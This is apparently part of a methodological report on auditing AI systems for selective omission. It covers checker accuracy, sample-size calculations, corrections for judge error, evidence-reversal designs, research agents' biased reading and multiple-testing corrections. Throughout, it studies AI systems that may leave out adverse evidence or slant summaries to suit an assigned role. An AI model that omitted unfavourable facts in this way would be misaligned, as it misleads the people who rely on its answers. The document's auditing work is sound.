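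Fox and colleagues tested eight designs for a judge that reads the transcript and the note. The designs differed in whether the instructions mentioned missing content, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether it judged the note once or eight times. For each design, they measured how often the judge scored the flawed note below the complete version, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.50. The results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

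An auditor usually has no complete version of a note to compare it with, and the judges did worse when they saw only one note. The two designs that looked for missing content and gave yes-or-no verdicts flagged 40% to 42% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of complete notes. A different family of models did better with one of the designs, flagging about 20% of notes with omissions and 1% to 4% of complete notes. The weak single-note results therefore depend partly on the model tested, although both families showed a gap between detecting omissions and detecting added content.

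### Why it helps to check one fact at a time

A judge that is asked whether a note omits anything has no particular passage to examine. If it first lists the facts the note should contain, it can look for each one separately. Both of the better methods in the benchmark do this. The first uses several model calls to extract the facts, grade their importance and check each one, then flags the note if any critical fact is absent. The second puts the same procedure in a single prompt, gives the model more room to reason, and flags any note that scores below 10 out of 10.

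Fox and colleagues tested how much of the improvement came from the list itself. On a held-out part of the benchmark, an ordinary judge scored 0.57 on omissions. Adding the list to its prompt raised the score to 0.63, and asking for a separate present-or-absent verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79. With more reasoning but no list, the ordinary judge scored 0.67.

The way an auditor combines the verdicts also affects how many omissions are caught. One missing fact among about 38 barely changes the share of facts present, which averaged 95.3% in complete notes and 92.9% in notes with an omission. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on this share caught 7.6% of the omissions. Using the same verdicts to flag any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6%.

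An omission auditor already has the reference list, so it is better to ask the checker for a verdict on each eligible item, and keep those verdicts, than to ask for one score for the whole answer.

The next table converts the benchmark's results into sample sizes with the 1/J² rule.

| Checker | Flags, notes with an omission | Flags, complete notes | J | Sample needed, relative to a perfect checker |
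|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no judge, asked once | 40.3% | 31.8% | 0.085 | about 138 times |
| Yes-or-no judge, asked eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% | 0.102 | about 96 times |
| Fact-by-fact pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 0.219 | about 21 times |
| Single prompt that lists and checks | 36.9% | 6.2% | 0.307 | about 11 times |

The rule assumes that the apparent rate has about the same variance as the true rate. This is roughly right for the pipeline when about 3.5% of notes have an omission, and for the single prompt when about 9% do. At higher rates both methods flag fewer notes than really have an omission, which lowers the variance and the sample needed. At lower rates, false alarms raise it. The full calculation, for 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, gives these numbers of independent answers per group:

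| True omission rates in the two groups | Perfect checker | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 4% | 1,138 | about 26,500 | about 27,500 |
| 5% and 10% | 432 | about 5,430 | about 5,180 |
| 10% and 20% | 196 | about 1,840 | about 1,600 |

The single prompt's higher sensitivity gives it no advantage when omissions are rare, because most of its flags are then false alarms. It costs about $0.05 a note, compared with $0.45 for the pipeline when each consultation has one note. But the pipeline identifies the missing fact, which an auditor needs in order to compare adverse with favourable items.

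### Planted omissions in other tests

The kind of omission an auditor plants can make a checker look better than it will be in practice. In *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues (2025) removed about half the sentences from French medical reports before a model summarised them. Two surgeons labelled 90 summaries without seeing the intended labels, and their labels matched the intended ones 95% of the time. GPT-4, prompted as a judge, caught 99% of the summaries with omissions, but only 68% of its flags were correct. If half the summaries were incomplete, it must also have flagged about 47% of the complete ones. At those rates, in an audit where 5% of answers had omissions, about one in ten of its flags would be correct.

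A simpler program that compared the vocabulary of the report and summary caught 88% of the omissions, and 93% of its flags were correct. A missing half of a report is much easier to detect than a single missing allergy, so this result is only weak evidence of how well the program detects individual missing facts.

Chen and colleagues asked models to review and repair answer keys, which list all the acceptable answers to a question. They had added two wrong entries to some keys and removed two correct entries from others. On keys listing words with a given meaning, a mid-sized model caught 86% of the wrong entries and 15% of the missing ones. A larger version of the same model found 37.5% of the missing entries, but it also proposed an average of 5.5 unnecessary additions to each complete key.

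They then tested GPT-5.1 on a task with no ambiguity, in which a mechanical rule such as "contains a double letter" decided which of 15 visible words belonged in the key. It found 64% of the missing words, but it also tried to add words to 54% of the complete keys. The difference was 9 points, with an interval from −1 to 20. For wrong entries, the difference was 30 points. On the word-meaning keys, the reviewer found 57% of missing entries but added something to 84% of complete keys.

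These net figures are somewhat harsh, because a success required naming a missing word, while any addition to a complete key counted as a false alarm. They still show why a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate from complete answers.

### How strict the checker should be

Checkers sometimes disagree about what counts as an omission rather than about whether a fact is present. Fox and colleagues measured this in their census of AI scribes by having the same model review 1,295 candidate errors of all kinds twice, under different instructions. The strict instruction was to reject a candidate if rejecting it was at all defensible. The lenient one was to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even if minor. The model upheld 9.3% of the candidates under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one.

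| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one upheld error |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Model from another company, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Original model, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The lenient review upheld every candidate that the panel had upheld, so the two standards differ in how strict they are. An auditor cannot use the correction formula to choose between them, because the checker's sensitivity and the true rate both depend on the standard.

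Under the strict standard, the panel upheld 32.2% of candidate errors in doses and measured values but only 6.1% of candidate omissions. A model's review of 40 rejected omissions helps explain the gap. The model classified 42.5% of them as immaterial and 22.5% as not required in that kind of note. In another 25%, the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. An auditor has to write rules for all three situations before checking begins.

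### How a checker creates false selectivity

If the checker finds one kind of omission more easily than another, a system that omits both equally often will appear selective. The benchmark's single prompt flagged 59% of notes that lacked a critical fact, but only 13% of those that lacked a less important one. Suppose a system omits a critical fact from 20% of one set of answers and a less important fact from 20% of another, and the checker's false-alarm rate is 6.2% for both. It would flag 16.7% of the first set and 7.6% of the second.

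If adverse facts are critical more often than favourable ones, the auditor would wrongly conclude that the system selectively omits adverse evidence. The same checker could also conceal the opposite pattern: if the system omitted critical facts from 5% of answers and less important ones from 20%, the checker would flag critical omissions in 8.8% of answers and less important ones in 7.6%. Collecting more answers would only narrow the interval around the wrong difference.

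Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives an exact formula for the distortion. For each group, the checker's bias is

false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate) − (1 − sensitivity) × true rate

and the error in the measured difference is one group's bias minus the other's. In the example with two equal rates of 20%, the biases are −3.2 and −12.4 points, which produces the false gap of 9.1 points.

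Crayton found such a distortion in a study of six models that answered questions about invented films, cities and scientists. An automatic scorer marked whether each answer made an unsupported claim. It agreed with a reference rater on 92% of a balanced sample, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across prompts. The sample was too small to show that the rates really differed.

A larger test on 300 matched cases gave clearer evidence. According to the scorer's ratings, a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points compared with a neutral prompt, but the reference rater's ratings put the rise at 2.3 points, which could have been due to chance. The reference rater was also an AI model, so the 7-point gap between them does not measure the scorer's error against human judgement.

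An auditor should therefore measure sensitivity and false alarms separately for each kind of item in the comparison. Using figures measured on one kind for another can make the result worse. Fiedler used an AI judge to compare two models' answers to biology questions. The judge's J was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other, and a correction that used the same error rates for both gave a high-confidence result in the wrong direction.

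### Human checks of flagged and unflagged answers

People can estimate both kinds of checker error by reviewing a random sample of flagged answers and another of unflagged ones. The reviewers should not know which answers the checker flagged. Checking only the flagged answers reveals false alarms but no missed omissions.

Suppose a checker flags 100 of 1,000 answers. Reviewers examine 50 of the flagged answers and confirm omissions in 45, which suggests that about 90 of the 100 have real omissions. They also examine 100 of the 900 unflagged answers and find omissions in 5, which suggests about 45 more. The estimated omission rate is therefore 13.5%, and the checker's estimated sensitivity is 90/135, or 67%. But the true omission rate among unflagged answers could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, so the checker may have missed omissions in 19 to 101 answers. Most of the uncertainty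 comes from this group, and the usual rule for dividing a sample between groups would have assigned it about 130 of the 150 reviews.

In the scribe census, two clinicians each reviewed a mix of upheld and rejected candidate errors without knowing the panel's decisions. A physician co-author confirmed 20 of 21 upheld errors, and an independent clinician confirmed 12 of 12. They also judged all 13 rejected candidates to be errors, which suggests that the panel was stricter than either clinician. However, the rejected candidates came from a group the panel had rated important, and the clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that these results cannot distinguish accurate flags from a tendency to accept whatever a reviewer is shown. Adding items known to be false would test for that tendency.

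Neither clinician searched whole notes for errors that nobody had proposed, so these checks cannot measure how many errors the census missed altogether. To measure that, reviewers need to work through the reference list themselves, and they need a written standard. Fox and colleagues cite one study in which ten clinicians reached only fair agreement on whether flagged documentation errors were genuine, and another in which physicians caught only a quarter to a third of the omissions planted in AI-drafted messages.

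The sample must also resemble the answers in the audit. Crayton found that 67% of the scorer's flags for the neutral prompt were correct in a sample with many difficult cases, compared with 96% in a balanced sample. On real notes from the scribe census, the single prompt flagged 85% of notes with a verified omission and 44% of notes in which the panel had verified no error. Some of those 44% may contain real omissions that the panel missed or rejected. If 15.4% of notes had an omission, as in the census, the prompt would flag about half of all notes. Correcting that figure with the sensitivity and false-alarm rate from the clinical-note benchmark would give an omission rate of 144%, which is impossible.

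### Combining human and machine labels

A small labelled sample may not be enough to correct for the checker's errors. Suppose the true omission rate is 10% and the benchmark's single prompt is used to check 1,000 answers. If the auditor estimates the prompt's error rates from 100 answers with planted omissions and 100 complete ones, the corrected omission rate has a standard error of about 7.8 points. If people instead check 200 random answers and the auditor uses only their results, the standard error is 2.1 points.

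Most of the 7.8-point standard error comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way to divide the labelled set between complete and incomplete answers to shorten the interval. The best division here has about four complete answers for each incomplete one, but it reduces the standard error only to 6.8 points. Crayton's correction was also imprecise, with 48 labelled answers per prompt. For one comparison, it gave an interval from −14.6 to 19.7 points, while rating the 300 matched cases directly gave 2.1 to 11.8.

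*Prediction-powered inference* starts from the human labels and uses the machine to improve them. People check a random sample of answers, and the machine checks both that sample and a much larger one. Fiedler gives the formula for a version called PPI++, which in an omission audit becomes

estimate = human rate + λ × (machine rate in the large sample − machine rate in the human-checked sample)

Suppose people find omissions in 10% of their sample. The machine flags 12% of the same answers but only 9% of the large sample, which suggests that the human-checked answers had slightly more omissions than usual. If λ is 0.5, the estimate falls by half of that 3-point difference, to 8.5%. The machine's average bias cancels out because it affects both machine rates equally. The auditor chooses λ to minimise the variance, so a useless checker gets a λ near zero and the estimate stays close to the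 human rate. The Rogan–Gladen correction, by contrast, gives more erratic estimates as the checker gets worse.

The saving depends on r, the correlation between human and machine labels. With a very large machine-checked sample and the best λ, the variance of the estimate is 1 − r² times what it would be with the human labels alone. A correlation of 0.5 therefore saves only 25% of the human labels, while 0.9 saves 81%. The table shows how many human labels alone would match the precision of 200 human labels combined with each checker, assuming independent answers.

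| Checker | True omission rate of 2% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-by-fact pipeline (24.6% sensitivity, 2.7% false alarms) | 206 | 220 | 227 |
| Single prompt (36.9%, 6.2%) | 206 | 222 | 236 |
| A much better checker (90%, 5%) | 259 | 451 | 704 |

Machine labels from the benchmark's two methods add little at any of these rates. Even the much better checker adds little when only 2% of answers have an omission, because its false alarms then outnumber its correct flags. Machine labels also cannot make up for sampling too few topics, because they don't reduce the variation between topics.

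Comparing systems takes more human work, because the method requires a labelled sample from each one. An auditor who compares adverse with favourable items likewise needs human labels for both kinds.

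## How much data does it take to show that omission is selective?

To show that omission is selective, an auditor has to find that the system omits adverse and favourable items at different rates when the items are equally relevant, come from evidence of similar quality and are equally easy for the system to find. A high omission rate alone is not evidence of selectivity, because a short answer leaves out almost everything.

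In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave AI judges claims with evidence on both sides and the option of answering that the evidence conflicted. A panel of three judges still picked a side on 28 of 150 claims (18.7%), and four individual models did so on 21.3% to 48.0%. These rates alone don't show that the judges ignored opposing evidence, because the models picked a side about as often on claims with too little evidence, where there was no opposing evidence to ignore.

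### The sample size for two omission rates

Suppose the system omits adverse items at a rate of p₁ and favourable items at a rate of p₂. For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the auditor needs this number of independent items of each kind:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

With rates of 15% and 10%, the two variances add up to 0.2175 and the squared difference is 0.0025, so n is about 683.

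| Adverse items omitted | Favourable items omitted | Independent items needed of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 2% | 373 |
| 12% | 10% | 3,838 |
| 15% | 10% | 683 |
| 20% | 10% | 196 |
| 30% | 10% | 59 |
| 55% | 50% | 1,562 |

Detecting a 5-point gap in omission rates takes more than twice as many items when the rates are near 50% as when they are near 10%, because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome is largest at 50%.

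Research on clinical trials suggests how large a gap to plan for. *Identifying outcome reporting bias in randomised trials on PubMed* covered 519 trials with 10,557 outcomes. Within a trial, incompletely reported outcomes had higher odds of being statistically non-significant, by a factor of 2.0 for measures of benefit and 1.9 for measures of harm. Dwan, Gamble and colleagues (2013), in *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias*, found three studies with odds ratios between 2.2 and 4.7. If a system omits 10% of favourable items, an odds ratio of 2.0 means it omits about 18% of adverse ones, and detecting that gap takes about 280 independent items of each kind. With an odds ratio of 4.7, it omits about 34% of adverse items, and detecting the gap takes only 42 of each kind.

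If the invented audit's 4,000 checks of adverse items and 6,000 checks of favourable items were all independent, the smallest gap it could detect around an omission rate of 10% would be about 1.7 percentage points. The checks are not all independent, so the smallest detectable gap is larger.

### Comparing both kinds of item within the same answer

Pooling items across queries can produce a gap between the omission rates for adverse and favourable items even when the system treats both kinds identically. Suppose half the queries have 8 adverse items and 2 favourable ones, and the system answers them briefly, omitting 50% of each kind. The other half have 2 adverse items and 8 favourable ones, and the system answers them at length, omitting 10% of each kind. The pooled omission rate is then 42% for adverse items and 18% for favourable ones.

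For each answer, the auditor calculates the omission rates for adverse and favourable information and subtracts the favourable rate from the adverse one. An answer that omits half of each kind scores zero, however short it is. The auditor then averages these differences over all the answers on a topic and uses each topic's average as one data point. This removes the effect of general brevity, but not a gap that arises because the checker finds one kind of omission more easily.

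Suppose the 40 topic differences in the invented audit have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The standard error of their average is 10/√40, or 1.6 points. Multiplying by about 2.9, the factor for 40 topics, gives a minimum detectable difference of about 4.5 points.

| Topics | Standard deviation of 5 points | 10 points | 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| 40 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
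| 80 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| 160 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.5 |

A standard deviation of 10 points is plausible even if the system's selectivity hardly varies between topics, because each topic has only 20 distinct adverse items and 30 favourable ones. If the system omits 10% of both kinds, and an item missing from one answer is missing from all five, chance alone gives the per-topic difference between adverse and favourable omission rates a standard deviation of 8.7 points. Real variation of 5 points between topics would bring the total to 10. More items per topic would reduce the chance variation, but more answers to the same queries would not.

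Using the same topics for adverse and favourable items also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the omission rate for each kind of item has a standard deviation of 20 points between topics, but the two rates move together closely enough that their difference has a standard deviation of only 10. An auditor who took the adverse items from 40 topics and the favourable ones from 40 others could detect only gaps of about 12.7 points or more.

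Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, measured this kind of difference in summaries of court decisions. They had two models summarise 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half of them criminal cases. The models did this both with no assigned role and in roles such as judge, prosecutor and defence attorney. Other models listed the facts in each decision, labelled each fact favourable, unfavourable or neutral to one side, and checked whether the summary included it. The score is the share of favourable facts that the summary included minus the share of unfavourable facts that it included.

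In criminal cases, the defence attorney's summaries favoured the defence by 1.2 or 4.1 points, depending on which model did the labelling and checking. The prosecutor's summaries also favoured the defence, by 0.1 or 1.9 points. Summaries written without a role favoured the defence more than either, by 4.7 or 4.8 points. The gap between the two roles was much larger for the court's legal reasoning, at about 7 points.

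Cho and colleagues conclude that the models select content to suit the role, but the results for facts only weakly support this. The published standard deviations describe variation between combinations of models, not between cases, so readers can't use them to calculate a margin of error. If the gap between the roles had a standard deviation of 10 points across cases, a study of 100 criminal cases could reliably detect a gap of about 2.8 points. The gap in facts is only 1 to 2 points, while the gap in reasoning is well above 2.8.

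Deciding what counts as favourable is also difficult. Three annotators with Swiss legal training judged whether summaries favoured a given side. Their agreement was moderate for criminal cases (kappa 0.47) but only fair for private law (0.28). Labelling errors shrink the measured gap, as checker errors do. If 10% of the items under each label belong under the other, a true gap of 5 points is measured as 4, and the auditor needs about 1.6 times as many items to detect it.

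### When a system has good reasons to omit adverse items

One objection to this comparison is that adverse items may deserve to be left out more often. They may come from smaller studies, describe rarer events or appear only in an appendix. Suppose a system omits 30% of minor items and 5% of major ones, whether adverse or favourable. If 80% of the adverse items and 40% of the favourable ones are minor, it omits 25% of the adverse items and 15% of the favourable ones. The 10-point gap comes entirely from the difference in importance, and comparing items within the same answer doesn't remove it.

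Differences in importance or quality can also hide selectivity. *Role of Editorial and Peer Review Processes in Publication Bias* (van Lent, Overbeke and Out, 2014) followed 472 reports of drug trials submitted to eight medical journals. The journals published 20.9% of the reports with positive results and 20.5% of those with negative results, and van Lent and colleagues found no sign that editors preferred positive trials. With 287 positive and 185 negative trials, the comparison could reliably detect only a gap of about 11 percentage points or more.

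A larger sample would not have settled the question. Senn, Berger and Roger (2012) point out in *Misunderstanding publication bias* that authors who expect editors to be harder on negative results will submit only their best negative studies. In their illustration, a negative study needs a quality score of 66 out of 100 to have the same chance of acceptance as a positive study that scores 46. Acceptance rates could then be equal even though editors were biased. Omission audits have the same problem if the reference lists include only serious harms but both major and minor benefits. Equal omission rates would then suggest that the system favours benefits.

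*Matching* deals with both problems. The auditor pairs each adverse item with a favourable one from the same reference list that is similar in relevance, study quality and accessibility, then compares omissions within the pairs. Accessibility includes a document's position in the search results and whether the finding appears in the abstract or deep in the text. The invented audit has 200 queries with four adverse items each, so it could have at most 800 pairs, and fewer if some items have no close match.

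Matching two pieces of evidence on one feature is not enough to show that omission is selective. *WORTH Benchmark* (2026) describes a test in which models selected evidence from a story. They chose an incriminating sentence in 25 of 37 runs and never chose the sentence next to it, which supported an alibi. The two sentences were equally easy to find, but the incriminating one contained several pieces of information, which could explain why the models chose it. One pair is also too few to show whether the models neglect exonerating evidence in general.

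People who rate relevance or quality may themselves be biased by the result. The European Association of Science Editors' *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises an experiment in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals assessed a trial report that came in two versions, differing only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions* reports that reviewers scored the methods at 8.24 in the positive version and 7.53 in the no-difference version, although the methods sections were identical. They also found an average of 0.41 errors in the positive version and 0.85 in the other.

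Raters should therefore not know which side an item favours. The auditor can rewrite "raised the risk of stroke by 40%" as "changed the risk of stroke by 40%" and ask raters how much a reader needs to know it. *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* (Button, Bal and colleagues, 2016) announced a similar pilot at *BMC Psychology*, in which reviewers first assessed a study's rationale and methods without seeing its results.

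Raters should not see the system's answer either. *OmitEHR* (2026), a method for finding omissions in summaries of hospital records, uses a model to estimate from the record alone how likely a clinician would be to include each sentence in a summary. A separate step checks whether the AI's summary covers that sentence. The model learns from clinicians' past summaries, so it may rate adverse findings as unimportant if those clinicians tended to leave them out.

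These methods only partly answer the objection. Raters can't be blind to the direction of an item such as "caused liver failure", and matched items may differ in ways that nobody recorded. In the example with minor and major items, a 20-point difference in the share of minor items that remained after matching would alone produce a gap of 5 points. An auditor should therefore be much more cautious about a gap of 4 or 5 points than about a gap of 20.

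### Reversing the evidence

The peer-review experiment did not need matching, because each version of the report served as a control for the other. An omission auditor can do the same by keeping the query fixed and reversing which side the evidence favours. For example, the auditor gives the system ten invented study reports on a drug. In one version, a large trial finds a benefit and a small one finds harm. In the other, the auditor swaps the findings and changes nothing else. If the system omits a study more often when it reports harm, the study's size, quality and position cannot be the reason.

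Experiments like this can find a bias that ordinary comparisons miss. *Authors are also reviewers* notes that reviewers in experiments are more likely to reject the negative version of a study. It adds that real positive and negative submissions could still have equal rejection rates if authors are more selective about which negative studies they submit.

Reversal can also reduce the sample size. If d is the share of studies that the system omits in one version but not the other, and δ is the difference between the two omission rates, the number of independent studies needed is

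n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

Suppose the system omits 15% of studies in their adverse version and 10% in their favourable version. If omission in one version were independent of omission in the other, the share of studies omitted in exactly one version (d) would be 22%, and the auditor would need 683 studies, each tested in both versions. But if the system omits 9% of studies in both versions, 6% only in the adverse version and 1% only in the favourable version, d is 7% and about 212 studies are enough.

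The design requires control over the documents, and a system trained on the real literature may discount an invented finding that contradicts it. In *Publication Prejudices*, human reviewers who assessed manuscripts with identical procedures but different results were likewise strongly biased against results that contradicted their own theoretical views. If every drug in the audit has a reputation for safety, the auditor can't tell whether the system omits findings because they are adverse or because they are surprising. The audit should therefore also include drugs with a reputation for harm.

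### What research agents read

In a September 2026 study, Xiao and colleagues changed the order of the evidence but not its content. AI research agents searched for evidence on 200 medical questions from MS2, a dataset built from systematic reviews. Each question had a pool of about 16 candidate studies, for a total of 3,169. Two language models each searched every pool three times, once with the studies in their original order, once with supporting evidence first and once with opposing evidence first. This made 1,200 runs, each with four rounds in which the agent chose a study to read.

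Each study had a score between −1 and 1, based on whether it reported an increase or a decrease in the outcome. The average score of the whole pool describes what the available evidence supports, and the average score of the studies opened describes what the agent read. Suppose a pool has six studies that score 1 and four that score −1, for an average of 0.2. If an agent opens three that score 1 and one that scores −1, the average of what it read is 0.5. Its report could cite all four studies accurately and still overstate the evidence in the pool.

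Xiao and colleagues tried to recover the pool's average from the studies the agent opened. They first predicted a score for every study in the pool. They then used the agent's choices to correct the average prediction:

estimate = average prediction + (1/K) × sum of [(score − prediction) / (N × s × r)]

N is the number of studies in the pool and K is the maximum number of rounds. For each study opened, s is the logged probability that the agent would select it in that round, and r is the probability that the search would last that long. In a pool of ten, random choice would give each study a selection probability of 0.1. If the ranking raises a study's probability to 0.3, its prediction error counts a third as much, and if the ranking lowers it to 0.05, the error counts twice as much. If the logged probabilities are correct and every study could have been selected, the estimate is right on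 average, even when the predictions are poor.

However, an estimate from four studies can be right on average but far off in any one run. The table shows the average error and the average change in the estimate between the supporting-first and opposing-first orders.

| Estimate | Average error | Change between orders |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the studies read | 0.174 | 0.245 |
| Predictions alone | 0.257 | 0 |
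| Full correction | 0.189 | 0.263 |
| Partial correction | 0.158 | 0.148 |

The full correction did worse than no correction. The partial version keeps about 55% of the correction, which pulls the estimate towards the predictions. Compared with the average of the studies read, the partial version reduced the error by 9.2% and the change between orders by 39.4%.

Much of this improvement may come from the predictions, which don't depend on the order. Xiao and colleagues tested this by comparing their method with simpler ways of pulling the estimate towards a fixed value. When the error was held equal, their method was less sensitive to order in 10 of 28 settings, with no clear difference in the other 18. When the sensitivity was held equal, the simpler method had the smaller error in 10 settings and theirs in 3. In another test, with a public research agent, the correction reduced the error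 from 0.573 to 0.229, but the predictions alone reduced it to 0.240.

Xiao and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole questions instead of single runs, because the six runs on each question share the same pool.

The corrected estimate can't measure how selective an agent is. If one agent reads mostly supporting studies and another mostly opposing ones, a successful correction gives both the same pool average. To measure the effect of selection, Xiao and colleagues ran another 4,800 searches in which either the agent or a random draw chose the studies, and either the agent or a fixed limit ended the search. The effect of the agent's choices was moderately repeatable, with an intraclass correlation of about 0.68 across three runs. Differences between corrected estimates correlated only weakly with this effect (rank correlations of 0.27 and 0.24 for the two models). To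 measure selectivity, an auditor should therefore compare the uncorrected average of the studies the agent read with the pool average.

The method also requires a fixed pool of studies and a search tool that records selection probabilities. An auditor of a commercial agent on the open web would rarely have these. If the agent could never open some of the studies, Xiao and colleagues report a range instead of a single estimate. When the agent can't open a quarter of the pool, the range is at least 0.5 wide on a scale from −1 to 1, however many runs the auditor collects.

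The scores don't separate adverse from favourable evidence either, since an increase in survival is good news and an increase in stroke is bad news. They also cover only the studies an agent opened, while an omission auditor would also have to record which studies the final report mentioned. Suppose an agent opens 40 of 100 adverse studies and mentions 30 of them, and opens 60 of 100 comparable favourable studies and mentions 45. It omits 70% of the adverse studies and 55% of the favourable ones. In each group it leaves out a quarter of the studies it opened, so the entire 15-point gap comes from the search.

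## What do many comparisons cost?

The sample sizes in the previous section are for one comparison between adverse and favourable items, but audits usually make many. Suppose an auditor tests 5 AI systems in 4 languages on 10 classes of medicine, and each time compares the omission rate for benefits with the rate for common side effects and with the rate for rare ones. That makes 5 × 4 × 10 × 2 = 400 comparisons.

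If no system is selective, each test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of a false finding. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) gives the expected number of false findings as the number of tests times the significance level. That is 3 for 60 tests and 20 for 400. An auditor who published those 20 results and left out the other 380 would seem to have found widespread selective omission.

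Even a small audit can produce false findings when it makes several comparisons. With m independent tests at the 5% significance level and no real differences, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95^m, which is 34% for 8 tests, 64% for 20 and over 99% for 100.

### Two error rates an auditor can control

The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false finding in a set of tests. The *Bonferroni correction* keeps this rate at or below 5% by dividing the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so with 400 tests a p-value must be no higher than 0.000125 to count as significant. *Holm's method* gives the same protection but starts with the smallest p-value and relaxes the limit at each step, so it never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni.

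The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of findings that are false. The *Benjamini–Hochberg method* controls this rate instead, so it allows a few false findings but misses fewer real differences.

Suppose 40 of the 400 comparisons involve a real difference, and each test would have 80% power on its own. With independent tests, the expected results are:

| Method | Real differences found, out of 40 | False findings |
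|---|---|---|
| No correction | 32 | 18 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | about 15 | about 0.7 |
| Bonferroni | about 6 | about 0.05 |

Without a correction, 36% of the findings are false. Bonferroni removes nearly all of these but misses 34 of the 40 real differences.

### A worked example

An auditor tests one system for selective omission in eight classes of medicine and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. Six are below 0.05.

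| Rank | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.00714 | 0.0125 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.00833 | 0.01875 |
| 4 | 0.027 | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.0125 | 0.03125 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| 7 | 0.200 | 0.025 | 0.04375 |
| 8 | 0.600 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Bonferroni's limit is 0.05/8, or 0.00625, for every test, so only the first result is significant. Holm's limits are 0.05/8, 0.05/7, 0.05/6 and so on. The first three p-values are within their limits and the fourth is not, so the auditor stops there with three findings.

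The Benjamini–Hochberg limit for rank i is i × 0.05/8. The auditor finds the largest p-value within its limit, which is the fifth, and counts it and all smaller p-values as findings. That makes five findings, including the fourth, although its p-value of 0.027 is above its own limit of 0.025.

Software usually reports adjusted p-values, which readers can compare directly with 0.05. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of language models' preferences, gives the Benjamini–Hochberg formula, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, divides by its rank, and takes the smallest result at that rank or any later one. The fourth adjusted p-value is therefore 0.048, the result calculated at the fifth rank.

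Under Holm's method, the fourth, fifth and sixth p-values all have an adjusted value of 0.135, because an adjusted value can't be lower than the one before it. The same thing happened when *evalci* reanalysed published scores for nine language models on MMLU. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, all with an adjusted p-value of 0.065. The correction covered all 36 pairs of models, because a ranking implies a comparison of every pair even if its author discusses only eight.

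### The price in sample size

Stricter limits require more data. Lazzeroni and Ray (2012), in *The cost of large numbers of hypothesis tests*, calculate how much more for Bonferroni. For one test at the 5% level with 80% power, the sample size is proportional to (1.96 + 0.84)². With 12 tests, the limit of 0.05/12 replaces 1.96 with 2.865, so the sample must grow by a factor of

((2.865 + 0.84)/(1.96 + 0.84))² = 1.75

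The last column of the table shows the factor applied to the previous section's example, where the omission rate is 15% for adverse items and 10% for favourable ones.

| Tests | Power if the sample stays the same | Sample needed for 80% power | Independent items needed of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1.00 times | 683 |
| 5 | 59% | 1.49 times | 1,016 |
| 12 | 47% | 1.75 times | 1,195 |
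| 100 | 25% | 2.37 times | 1,620 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 3.06 times | 2,091 |

The first few extra tests increase the required sample size the most. Going from 1 test to 12 adds 75% to the sample, while going from 12 to 100 adds another 36%. An auditor who can't collect more data can instead accept a larger minimum detectable difference. With 40 topics, it rises from the 4.5 points in the previous section to about 6.2 points for 12 tests and 7.3 for 100.

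These factors apply to the data for each test. If an auditor uses the same answers to test 12 kinds of item, 1.75 times as many answers may be enough for all of them. But if the 12 tests are for 12 languages, each language needs its own answers, so the total is 12 × 1.75, or 21 times the data for one test. Dividing an audit into subgroups therefore usually increases the data needed far more than the correction does.

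The power in the table is the chance of detecting one particular difference. MDRC's *Statistical Power in Evaluations That Investigate Effects on Multiple Outcomes* notes that studies with many tests can define power in other ways. If three of the 12 differences are real and the sample stays the same, the auditor has a 47% chance of detecting each one, but about an 86% chance of detecting at least one if the tests are independent. That is enough to support the claim that the system is selective somewhere, but not to reliably list the places where it is selective.

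### When the tests are correlated

Tests in an audit often share data, so their errors tend to occur together. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs at the 5% level produced at least one false finding in 19% of simulations, compared with the 26% expected from independent tests. A Bonferroni correction reduced this to 4.2%.

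Correlation between the 400 tests does not change the expected number of false findings, which is still 20, but one audit might have none and the next 60. An auditor who finds many significant results for one system therefore can't rule out chance, since a few unusual topics may have affected all of them.

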